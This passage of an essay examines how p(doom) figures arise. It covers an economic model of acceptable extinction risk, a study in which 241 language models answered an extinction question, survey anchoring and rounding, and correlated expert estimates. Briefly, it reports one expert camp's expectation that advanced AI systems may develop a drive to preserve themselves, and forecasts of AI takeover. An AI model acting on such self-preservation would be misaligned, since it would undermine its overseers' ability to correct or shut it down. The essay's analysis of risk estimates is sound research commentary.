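| Yann LeCun | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

Many other values would fit equally well. For example, setting all four probabilities to 50 percent gives 19 percent, which Growiec and Prettner match to Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20 percent.

Their most striking result doesn't use the list at all. They ask what risk of immediate extinction a planner acting for all of humanity should accept in return for much faster economic growth. The model compares a world that grows at 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover with one that grows at 30 percent if the takeover goes well. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year and what they consider realistic risk aversion, the planner should accept a risk of no more than 0.28 percent. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028 percent, which a hurried reader could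 easily pass on.)

This limit depends heavily on the risk-aversion parameter θ, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

| θ | Highest risk of immediate extinction worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (preferred value) | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

When θ is 1 or less, rising consumption can improve life without limit, so a sufficiently rich future can compensate for a large chance of having no future. When θ is above 1, consumption can improve life only up to a ceiling. The paper's results imply that when θ is 1.5, people at today's level of consumption are already more than 99 percent of the way to that ceiling. Even unlimited wealth would add less than 1 percent to their welfare, so it can't justify more than a tiny risk of death.

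The economist Charles Jones, whose earlier work Growiec and Prettner build on, found the same dependence. He treats the development of advanced AI as a single gamble between rapid growth and extinction. In his model, too, high risk aversion makes additional consumption much less valuable compared with staying alive. He also considers that AI might cure diseases and reduce deaths generally, which would make the gamble more attractive at any value of θ. Growiec and Prettner add the possibility that disaster comes long after a successful start.

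This part of the work uses p(doom) figures mainly for comparison with the acceptable risk. If the acceptable risk is 0.28 percent, the planner should refuse the gamble whether experts say 10 percent or 1 percent. Anchoring that made the experts' estimate ten times too high would therefore not change the decision, but choosing θ = 1 instead of 1.5 would.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much the planner should be willing to pay to eliminate the risk, and this result depends more on the adopted numbers. With θ = 1, removing a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5 percent of all consumption, every year, forever. If there is also a 10 percent chance that an initially successful AI causes extinction after 50 years, the amount rises to 94 percent. If both risks are 1 percent instead of 10, it falls to about 25 percent. That is still vastly more than the world spends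 on AI safety, so a tenfold error in the inputs would change the recommended amount but not the conclusion that spending is too low.

These results are hard to turn into a budget because the calculation gives the value of removing the risk entirely and doesn't estimate how much risk a given amount of research would remove. If nobody knew how to use the money, spending a quarter of the world's consumption on safety would achieve little.

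The other difficulty is that the calculation starts after AI has taken over, so it uses only p₃ and p₄. Growiec and Prettner set each of these at 10 percent for both Musk and the superforecasters. In their model, both should therefore pay the same 94 percent of consumption, although Musk's total p(doom) is 40 times as high. The whole difference between them lies in p₁ and p₂, which the calculation leaves out. Growiec and Prettner also write that even LeCun's low estimate would justify paying at least 10 percent of consumption. But the 1 percent values they use for him amount to a risk of about 2 percent once AI has taken over, which is 200 times his total in the table. The results depend mostly on components that the economists chose, although a reader would naturally think that they came from these people's published estimates.

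Growiec and Prettner also restate the figures slightly differently in their paper. They describe Toby Ord's one in six as a 16.7 percent probability of human extinction by 2100, but Ord's estimate also covered disasters that leave survivors, had a later end date and came with a warning about how rough his figures were.

### What language models answer

Large language models learn from text that probably includes many of the articles, surveys and forum posts that give p(doom) figures. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 of these models the broad version of AI Impacts' extinction question.

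The models came from 33 developers. Kauk asked each model for a probability, a range it was 90 percent confident contained the right value, the most likely cause and a short explanation. He repeated the question five times at every reasoning setting the model offered and averaged the answers. The models had no web access, so they could not look up current estimates.

| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 |
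|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models agree with each other far more closely than the researchers do. This is partly because each model's five answers were averaged, which smooths out random variation, while each researcher answered once. Kauk's figures on the models' consistency suggest that single answers would have had a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, which is still only about a quarter of the researchers'.

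This agreement is weaker support for 10 percent than 241 independent estimates would be, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and companies use similar methods to shape their answers. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, adjusted by training. He warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

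The agreement is also increasing. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released from that date on. The upper ends of the newer models' ranges were higher, but their average estimates were not. The models may be converging because their training data overlap more and include more published estimates. Kauk also considers whether newer models have some real knowledge of what AI systems can do, but says the results don't show this.

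Price made more difference to the estimate than age did. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0 percent at $0.03 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) to 13.2 percent at $16. More expensive models are usually more capable, so more capable models may give higher figures. But price is only a rough measure of capability, and the study can't show why estimates rise with price. An expensive model might reason better about the danger, or it might have retained more of what people worried about AI have written.

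Giving the models more time to reason hardly changed their estimates. The upper end of the range was 2.7 points higher at the highest reasoning setting than at the medium setting, so extra reasoning mostly widened the uncertainty. The main cause given was loss of control over AI in 88 percent of answers and competition between companies or countries in 10 percent. If the models' 10 percent risk estimate were only a convenient round number, their answers would not necessarily agree so much on the cause. This agreement suggests that the models learned a common story about AI risk along with a common figure.

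About 18 percent of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. This is weak evidence for or against copying. Kauk counted any explanation that contained a word from a list, so "experts disagree" would count even with no number cited. A model could also have used published figures in the other 82 percent without mentioning them, because its explanation need not describe how it produced its answer.

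The models' median was twice the researchers', so the models did not simply repeat the published answer to the question they were asked. They could have picked up 10 percent from the version of the survey question about losing control of AI, from the lower end of Hinton's range, or from hundreds of less famous statements. They could also have compromised between low and high estimates. The number alone isn't enough to determine which of these happened.

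Kauk used a single English prompt, the default settings and one commercial service, and he notes that a model's output is not a belief. He suggests testing for copying by withholding published estimates from a model's training data and checking whether its answer changes. Researchers could also insert different arbitrary numbers before the question, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their wheel. That would be much easier, but it would show only whether a number in the prompt can change the answer, not where the usual 10 percent comes from.

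The origin of a chatbot's estimate matters to users even if the estimate seems reasonable. Someone who reads that experts put the risk at 10 percent and then asks a chatbot for a second opinion will probably get an answer close to 10 percent. If that answer derives from the same experts, she has counted their estimates twice.

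## How the form of the question pulls the answer

A questionnaire can suggest a number even to someone who has never read an expert's p(doom). Many include example probabilities or a list of answers to choose from, and even an empty box followed by a percent sign suggests a range. The most striking known example of this effect comes from a survey of the public that accompanied a forecasting tournament.

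### Five percent or one in fifteen million

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated the risk of various catastrophes. Alongside the tournament, the institute asked 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, some of the same questions, as Williams notes. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described this public survey to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute recruited the respondents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies.

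The public's median estimate was a 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2 percent chance of extinction caused by AI. Both numbers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger first thought that the institute could have just asked random people on the internet.

The institute then gave people from the same sample a new version of the questions. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

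| Median risk by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In a world of 8 billion people, a 5 percent chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. This difference is large enough to change decisions that ordinary anchoring would not. In Growiec and Prettner's economic model, the planner should refuse the AI gamble at a risk of either 10 percent or 1 percent, but should take it at a risk of 1 in 30 million.

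The lower numbers aren't obviously better. Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century from asteroids and comets alone at 1 in a million, one of the few risks on his list that scientists can estimate from a long physical record. Anyone who roughly accepts his figure can't put extinction from all causes at 1 in 15 million, even if they think AI poses no risk.

The medians also don't show how the more worried half of respondents answered. At least half must have answered 1 in 15 million or less in the second version, but the others could have stayed at 5 or 10 percent, and the average would then still be several percent.

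### Format, examples or a second try

The second version changed both the format of the answer and the examples that came before it, and either change could have lowered the estimates. People usually use percentages for fairly likely events, such as a party winning an election, and "1 in X" for very unlikely ones, such as winning the lottery. A risk of 0.1 percent can therefore sound low, while the same risk stated as 1 in 1,000 sounds high. Someone who has just read about the chances of being struck by lightning or of a newborn becoming president also has several very small numbers in mind, whatever format she answers in.

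A third difference was that the respondents had already answered once. When researchers ask the same question again and include a list of very unlikely events, people may take it as a hint that their first answers were too high.

Randomly assigning new respondents to four groups would be enough to separate the effects. The XPT survey covers only two of the four combinations, and it did not use separate groups for them.

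| | No examples, or only common events | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% in the XPT survey | Missing |
| "1 in X" | Missing | 1 in 15 million in the XPT survey |

One commenter on the result proposed testing the two missing combinations of answer format and examples. Some people would answer in percentages after reading that the lifetime risk of death by lightning is 0.0003 percent. Others would answer as "1 in X" after reading about common events, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If only the first group gave tiny numbers, the examples would be responsible, and if only the second did, the format would be. If the two contributed equally, each would lower the estimate by a factor of about 870, which is still far larger than most disagreements between experts.

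The institute has some evidence that the examples affect people's answers. In another follow-up, it removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. According to Karger, they may have been badly calibrated, or they may have been trying to say that the risk is very low, in which case their exact number means little.

Examples can also inform people, and they don't always push estimates down. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The answer is around 1 in 50,000. The example helped because she knew something about how the two dangers compare. Hardly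 anyone knows how the risk from lightning compares with the risk of extinction by AI, so the same example may give people a number without helping them judge the AI risk. Karger expects examples to improve forecasts of rare events on average, but he said that nobody yet knows whether they do.

Psychologists have found a related effect in the laboratory, where people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every separate way it could come about. If a project could succeed in ten ways, each with a 6 percent chance, the repeated 6s may make success seem remote even though they add up to 60 percent. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. They suspected that these people had misread the information.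 Some of the XPT respondents may have been confused too, but a small subset could not have moved the median so far.

Results from experts would be more useful, but as of September 2024, Karger said, the institute had not tried the second version on them or on the superforecasters. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker for both groups, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect much weaker than a factor of 600,000 could still be enormous. If the change of format cut the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, both would end up near 1 in 300,000, about the lifetime risk of death by lightning.

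The public may be an unreliable guide to the other groups. The Forecasting Research Institute later scored all three groups on 38 shorter-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and both the experts and the superforecasters did substantially better than the public. Among the public, those with more accurate short-term forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Greater forecasting skill may lower people's estimates even when the question asks for a percentage.

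Karger also described a larger experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, on how best to ask about low probabilities. It uses questions with known answers, such as the chance of being killed by a falling fridge, to test which format produces the most accurate replies. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats do better than others, though Karger wasn't sure this would hold up. Even if one format clearly did best, that wouldn't show it works for questions about AI risk, because last year's deaths from lightning are a good guide to this year's and AI has no comparable record. He suggested working up to the harder questions in steps, for example by asking about the risk of dying from lightning 50 years from now.

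### What people mean by five percent

Because of the XPT result, some people suspect that a p(doom) of 5 percent often means "extremely unlikely but not impossible", and that the person giving it would have been equally happy with 1 in a million. Karger offers an anecdote in support. A New York Times journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her estimate. Karger recalls that she said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, then gave a figure of about 15 percent.

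According to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, people tend to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1 and to overestimate rare events. One explanation is that estimates near either end have more room for error on one side. Someone who thinks an event has a 0.1 percent chance can easily write down a number 5 percentage points too high, but can't write one 5 points too low. Averaging many answers doesn't necessarily remove the error, because most people err in the same direction. This would make 5 percent an overestimate if extinction by AI is in fact a rare event, but that is the point in dispute.

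Katja Grace answers the suspicion in AI Impacts' FAQ. She first argues that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001 percent, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0 or 1. It's hard to see why they would write 5.

A critic replied that nearly all the percentages people encounter are between 1 and 99, so someone who wants to express "extremely unlikely" picks a number that sounds low within that range, such as 5. The same probability, written as 1 in 20 next to the 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, would sound alarmingly high. This explains why few people write 0.0001 percent, but not why they would choose 5 over 1. In 2023, about 42 percent of AI Impacts' respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability below 5 percent, so answers that low were common.

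The public's other answers in the XPT survey also count against the critic. Their median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.001 percent, or 1 in 100,000, so half of them answered that low or lower without seeing any examples. Their median for extinction caused by nuclear war by the same date was 1 percent. Questions about 2050 and 2100 may have encouraged them to give a smaller number for 2030, but they were evidently able to use tiny percentages when they thought a risk was tiny.

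Grace's second argument is that many researchers gave answers such as 10 or 50 percent, and it would be odd if those were sincere while the 5s stood for something minuscule. In the 2023 survey, about 20 percent of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 5 but less than 10 percent. If all of them really meant zero, 62 percent of respondents would be below 5 percent and the median would drop, perhaps to 1 percent. But the mean would fall only from 9 percent to about 8, because nearly all of it comes from people who answered 10 percent or more. The mean would fall below 1 percent only if most of those people were exaggerating as well. Khan's optimistic 15 percent suggests that a few of them might have been.

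Third, she argues that the XPT effect is extreme and surprising, and that to her knowledge only one study has observed it. Even if it were common, we would still need to know whether the lower answers are more reliable. This is a fair point about the numbers, since 1 in 15 million is hard to defend. But if the same people can give both answers, the 5 percent is also harder to trust.

Finally, Grace argues that if a few examples of rare events could correct people's estimates, those who think about AI risk for longer should come across such examples and lower their numbers. But researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of very capable machines give similar or somewhat higher estimates. Some of them took up the subject because they were already concerned, however, so the comparison can't show how more thought changes any one person's estimate. Those who read most about AI risk have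 probably also seen the most published percentages. The critic adds that people who have stated a percentage are anchored to it and will find it hard to change their minds. If so, more thought would do little to change a percentage, even one first given as a figure of speech.

Researchers could test some of this by asking each person about the risk in more than one way. They could ask a respondent who writes 5 percent whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than drawing the ace of spades from a shuffled pack, a chance of about 2 percent. If she says it is much less likely, she did not mean her 5 percent literally. They could also ask first for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and only then for a number. Or they could show a respondent what her answers imply together and let her revise them. Someone who gives 5 percent for extinction from any cause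 and 4 percent for extinction from AI would learn that she attributes at least four fifths of the danger to AI.

### Lists of answers

A list of answers can also act as an anchor. In 2021 a survey asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any point in time and offered 33 answers. They started at 0.0001 percent, included every whole percentage from 1 to 10 and then rose to 100 in steps of 5. The organizer of a similar survey, who had asked for a probability without listing options, objected that fourteen of the answers were below 10 percent and only two were above 90. The critic thought respondents would take such fine distinctions among low answers as a sign that low answers were normal. The low numbers also came first, and 65 percent was three pages down on the critic's screen, but the critic doubted that the order made much difference.

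One argument for finer steps at low probabilities is that moving from 0.001 to 0.01 percent makes the risk ten times larger, while moving from 50 to 55 percent hardly changes it. The same argument applies at high probabilities, because moving from 99 to 99.9 percent makes survival ten times less likely. Yet the list had no options between 95 and 100 percent, and it included 100 percent but not 0.

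It isn't clear whether this list pulled people's answers up or down. Someone who took the many low options as a hint about what others believe would answer low, while someone who assumed that the middle of a list is a moderate choice would be drawn to the seventeenth option, 20 percent, which is four times the usual median among AI researchers. Randomly giving half of the respondents the list and the other half an empty box would show which effect is stronger.

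Broad answer categories also lose information. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum that geopolitical forecasts become less accurate when forecasters have to use words or scales with too few categories, and that the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters lose the most accuracy. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman noted that precision improved accuracy especially for very rare events. On a scale whose lowest category is "under 5 percent", someone who puts the probability at 4 percent and someone who puts it at 1 in a million give the same answer.

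AI Impacts' question about "extremely bad" outcomes doesn't give respondents a list of percentages to pick from, but having to divide 100 percent among five outcomes may also influence their answers. Someone who thinks the worst outcome has a 0.0001 percent chance must make the other four add up to 99.9999 percent, and will probably round the worst to 0 or 1 percent instead. Someone with no idea may split the total evenly and give every outcome, including human extinction, 20 percent. With only three outcomes, the same person would give each about 33 percent.

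### Questions that don't ask for a probability

A survey can avoid numerical anchors by not asking for a number. In a 2023 poll, YouGov asked the public how likely various threats were to cause the end of the human race, with no deadline. 44 percent called AI "somewhat" or "very" likely to do so, and 70 percent said the same of nuclear war. But "somewhat likely" can mean 5 percent to one person and 60 percent to another, and listing a threat may make people worry about something they had never considered.

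The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such dangers, instead asked people in the United States and the Netherlands to write down what they thought were the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7 percent of the Americans and 11 percent of the Dutch included AI, according to the research organization Rethink Priorities (2024), which notes that an open question is more likely to pick up threats that come to mind unprompted. In its own 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities had asked people to choose the most likely cause from a list, and 4 percent chose AI while 42 percent chose nuclear war.

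| Form of the question, all put to members of the public | Result for AI |
|---|---|
| Probability of extinction by 2100, as a percentage | Median of 2% |
| The same, as "1 in X" after examples of rare events | Median of 1 in 30 million |
| How likely it is to end the human race, in words | 44% say "somewhat" or "very" likely |
| Most likely cause of extinction, from a list | 4% choose it |
| Three most likely causes by 2100, in their own words | 7% (US) and 11% (Netherlands) name it |

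The samples differed, so the form of the question can't explain every difference in the table. But the results don't have to conflict. A person might put the risk from AI at 2 percent and from nuclear war at 3, call both "somewhat likely", choose nuclear war from the list and, when asked for three causes, write down war, climate change and disease. She would look worried about AI in one poll and unconcerned in the others. The open question measures which dangers come to mind, and that probably depends on recent news. It doesn't measure how likely people think those dangers are.

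O'Donovan and colleagues used an open question in their 2025 survey of AI researchers. Comparing their results directly with AI Impacts' percentages would not isolate the effect of the question, because they also chose their own population of researchers and had a much lower response rate. If fewer researchers brought up extinction unprompted, the reason could be the question or who answered it. The cleanest test would be for one survey to ask a random half of its respondents the open question before asking anyone for a probability.

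### Why a median can stay at 5 percent

Even when people can type any number, they mostly choose round ones such as 1, 5, 10 and 50 percent, a pattern called heaping. Few people would describe their p(doom) as 6 or 13 percent, because that would suggest a precision they don't have. Someone who thinks the risk is a little higher than last year may therefore give the same answer as before.

In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, everyone always reports their estimate of the risk as 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent, whichever is nearest. In the first year, 30 believe the risk is 1 percent, 35 believe 4 percent, 25 believe 8 percent and 10 believe 20 percent. By the second year everyone's belief has risen by half, and by the third it is double its original level.

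| Number of researchers | Year 1: believe → report | Year 2: believe → report | Year 3: believe → report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% → 1% | 1.5% → 1% | 2% → 1% |
| 35 | 4% → 5% | 6% → 5% | 8% → 10% |
| 25 | 8% → 10% | 12% → 10% | 16% → 20% |
| 10 | 20% → 20% | 30% → 20% | 40% → 50% |
| **Median** | 4% → 5% | 6% → 5% | 8% → 10% |
| **Mean** | 5.7% → 6.6% | 8.6% → 6.6% | 11.4% → 13.8% |

Between the first and second years, every researcher becomes more worried, but no answer changes. Then beliefs rise by the same amount again, and the reported median doubles. A journalist following this survey would report a year of calm and then sudden alarm, although concern had grown steadily.

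Real researchers' beliefs are more spread out than this, so a general shift would move at least some people from one round number to the next. The mean and the share answering 10 percent or more would reflect part of the shift, but the median would often stay the same. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median for an "extremely bad" outcome would not have changed if 7 percent of all respondents had switched from 5 percent to 1 percent, or if 11 percent had switched from 5 percent to 10 percent.

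Because answers heap on round numbers, that median could stay at 5 percent between 2022 and 2023 while the mean fell. The unchanged median is therefore only weak evidence that researchers' views were stable. It is also only weak evidence that they were copying a published figure, because people who had never heard of the survey would still tend to round to 5. But heaping can't explain why the median was 5 percent rather than 1 or 10, and it could have been different, since Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2 percent for the same question.

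Answers given as "1 in X" would still heap on round numbers. These would be 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, and moving from one to the next changes the risk at least tenfold. A small change in belief could then produce an even larger jump in the median.

A survey could distinguish heaping, the tendency to answer in round numbers, from anchoring on the published 5 percent by also asking about unlikely events that have no famous estimate. If researchers answer 5 percent just as often for those events, they are probably rounding out of habit. If they answer 5 percent more often for AI extinction than for events they consider about equally likely, some may have taken the number from the headlines.

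## Whether agreement between estimates is independent

Most of the famous p(doom) figures lie between 5 and 25 percent, but they are only a selection of the estimates people have given. Surveys that record every participant's answer better show how much people agree.

### How closely the estimates agree

In the XPT, different kinds of forecasters answered the same questions at the same time. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that about half of the 170 participants were superforecasters and half were experts on particular risks. They first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts with people of their own type. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone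 debated and forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

| Median probability of extinction caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 200 | Nearly 40 | 8 |

The AI experts were more worried at every date, but the ratio between the two groups' medians shrinks at later dates. People usually quote the figures for 2100, where the groups look most alike.

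Opinions within each group differed far more. Excluding answers of exactly 0, the highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Two of the AI experts gave extremely low numbers, and the other 27 gave estimates spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

How serious these disagreements are depends on whether one compares ratios or differences. Two superforecasters who say 1 in a million and 1 in a billion differ by a factor of 1,000, but both think extinction by AI is extremely unlikely. Two AI experts who say 10 and 60 percent differ by only a factor of six, yet they would probably disagree about most AI policies.

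People who work on preventing catastrophe give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. One critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, and had given them memos by prominent members of the community. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Either way, such a meeting, like the 2008 conference in Oxford, mostly attracts people who are already concerned.

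The question these leaders answered covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and it didn't specify AI or any other cause. One respondent put extinction alone below 10 percent.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about the risk of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of all people die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports separate results for two scenarios. If AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, the median expert puts the risk by 2100 at 2 percent. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by then, the median is 10 percent. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous each scenario is and still have very different p(doom)s if they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

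| Group | Year | Event by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, XPT | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, XPT | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | About 2% |
| AI experts, XPT | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 3% |
| Experts, LEAP, slow progress | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% |
| Experts, LEAP, rapid progress | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 10% |
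| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 25% |

Opinion as a whole has converged much less than the headline figures suggest. The highest median in the table is 66 times the lowest. Some of that gap arises because the estimates are for different events. The superforecasters, for example, thought a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was more than five times as likely as extinction. But even for the same event and date, the AI experts' median was eight times the superforecasters'. Experienced forecasters can disagree too. Samotsvety, a group of 13 forecasters, put the chance of AI with the wrong goals taking over by 2100 at 25 percent, assuming no other catastrophe came first.

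### What a thousand estimates are worth

When many people agree, counting them can exaggerate the strength of the evidence if their estimates are correlated. The effective number of independent estimates is how many unrelated estimates would carry as much information as a given set of correlated ones.

To calculate it, suppose that n people's errors all have the same variance, σ² (the average squared error), and that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means everyone makes the same error. When we add up the n errors, the variance of the sum contains n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

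σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average of m unrelated estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 estimates and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 1,000 divided by 200.8, or about 5.

| Correlation between errors | 10 estimates count as | 100 count as | 1,000 count as |
|---|---|---|---|
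| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.2, the limit is five, and a hundred people nearly reach it. AI Impacts' 2,778 respondents in 2023 would still count as only about five. Nobody knows the real correlation for p(doom) estimates, but the table shows that even a weak one greatly reduces the effective number in a large survey.

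Forecasters' errors can be correlated even if no one copies anyone else. For example, 1,000 people might forecast a candidate's share of the vote after reading the same opinion poll. The poll is typically off by 2 percentage points, and each reader's interpretation typically adds an error of 4. The correlation between any two readers' errors is the shared fraction of the variance, 2² / (2² + 4²), or 0.2. Averaging the forecasts removes almost all of the readers' own errors but none of the poll's, so the average is still typically off by 2 points. The average forecast of five equally skilled people who each read a separate poll would be just as accurate.

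Nobody in the example anchored on anyone else's forecast, but the correlation would have been the same if all 1,000 people had started from a pundit's guess that was equally unreliable. A high correlation is therefore a reason to give the estimates less weight, but it doesn't show that people anchored.

A wide spread of answers doesn't show that errors are unrelated, either. The vote forecasts would typically fall 4 points above or below their average, but that scatter comes only from the readers' own errors. The poll's error shifts every forecast in the same direction, so nobody can see it until the votes are counted. Similarly, superforecasters who disagree by a factor of 100 billion could still share an error that makes nearly all of them too optimistic or too pessimistic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the total variation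 in LEAP experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, but neither half measures an error that the whole panel shares.

Researchers can estimate how correlated forecasters' errors are once they know the right answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the XPT's short-term questions, taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance. That could not have happened if everyone had made the same mistakes. But many of these questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that change slowly. Forecasters could make largely separate errors on such questions and still share a mistaken assumption about machines more capable than any that exist.

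Experts' estimates seem likely to share assumptions, because opinions about AI risk are correlated. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. In the extreme case where everyone with the same outlook made the same errors, the 111 experts would provide only about two independent opinions.

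Field didn't report p(doom) estimates, so the survey shows how beliefs cluster but not how closely the resulting numbers match. It does suggest that some of the correlation could come from reading the same safety literature. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of those less familiar with it. Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature, but people who already find the danger plausible may also be more likely to read it. In either case, its readers encounter many of the same arguments. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample had also taken part in the same fellowship programme.

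The survey also shows that experts who agree with the same statement can still disagree about the risk. In it, 77 percent said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent said that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### What each explanation predicts

Separate judgment, shared evidence, deference and anchoring each predict a different response to new information.

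| Why estimates agree | A respected expert's figure, given without reasons | A number that people know is random | News that a widely read argument is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judgment | Little effect | No effect | Moves only the few who relied on it |
| Shared evidence | Little effect | No effect | Moves most people |
| Deference | Moves those who trust the expert | No effect | Moves people once the expert changes his mind |
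| Anchoring | Moves people even if they distrust the expert | Moves people | Little effect |

The random number is the cleanest test because it should affect estimates only through anchoring. The other tests are easier to run in practice but harder to interpret.

We should expect people who know little about AI risk to change their estimates most whether the cause is anchoring, deference or ordinary persuasion, so this pattern can't be used to detect anchoring. Newcomers have good reason to defer to someone better informed, and arguments can persuade them more because they haven't already taken those arguments into account.

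### Months of debate without convergence

Participants in the XPT had plenty of opportunity to defer to one another or anchor on earlier estimates. The organizers gave them background material that included earlier expert estimates where these existed, and offered money for persuasive arguments and for accurate predictions of what other participants would forecast. Yet *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views.

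If participants had deferred heavily to one another, the two groups should have moved closer together. If the earlier estimates had been strong anchors, people who had all seen them should not have ended up so far apart. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that people simply adopt a famous number when they see it. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because the organizers had no comparison group that hadn't seen the estimates.

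Anchoring could have contributed to the stalemate, because participants recorded their own forecasts before discussing them, and people can anchor on their own first number as well as on someone else's. Independent judgment would also explain why people held firm, if each side had already heard the other's best arguments and found them weak.

Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when they were at less risk of being embarrassed by a wrong forecast. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

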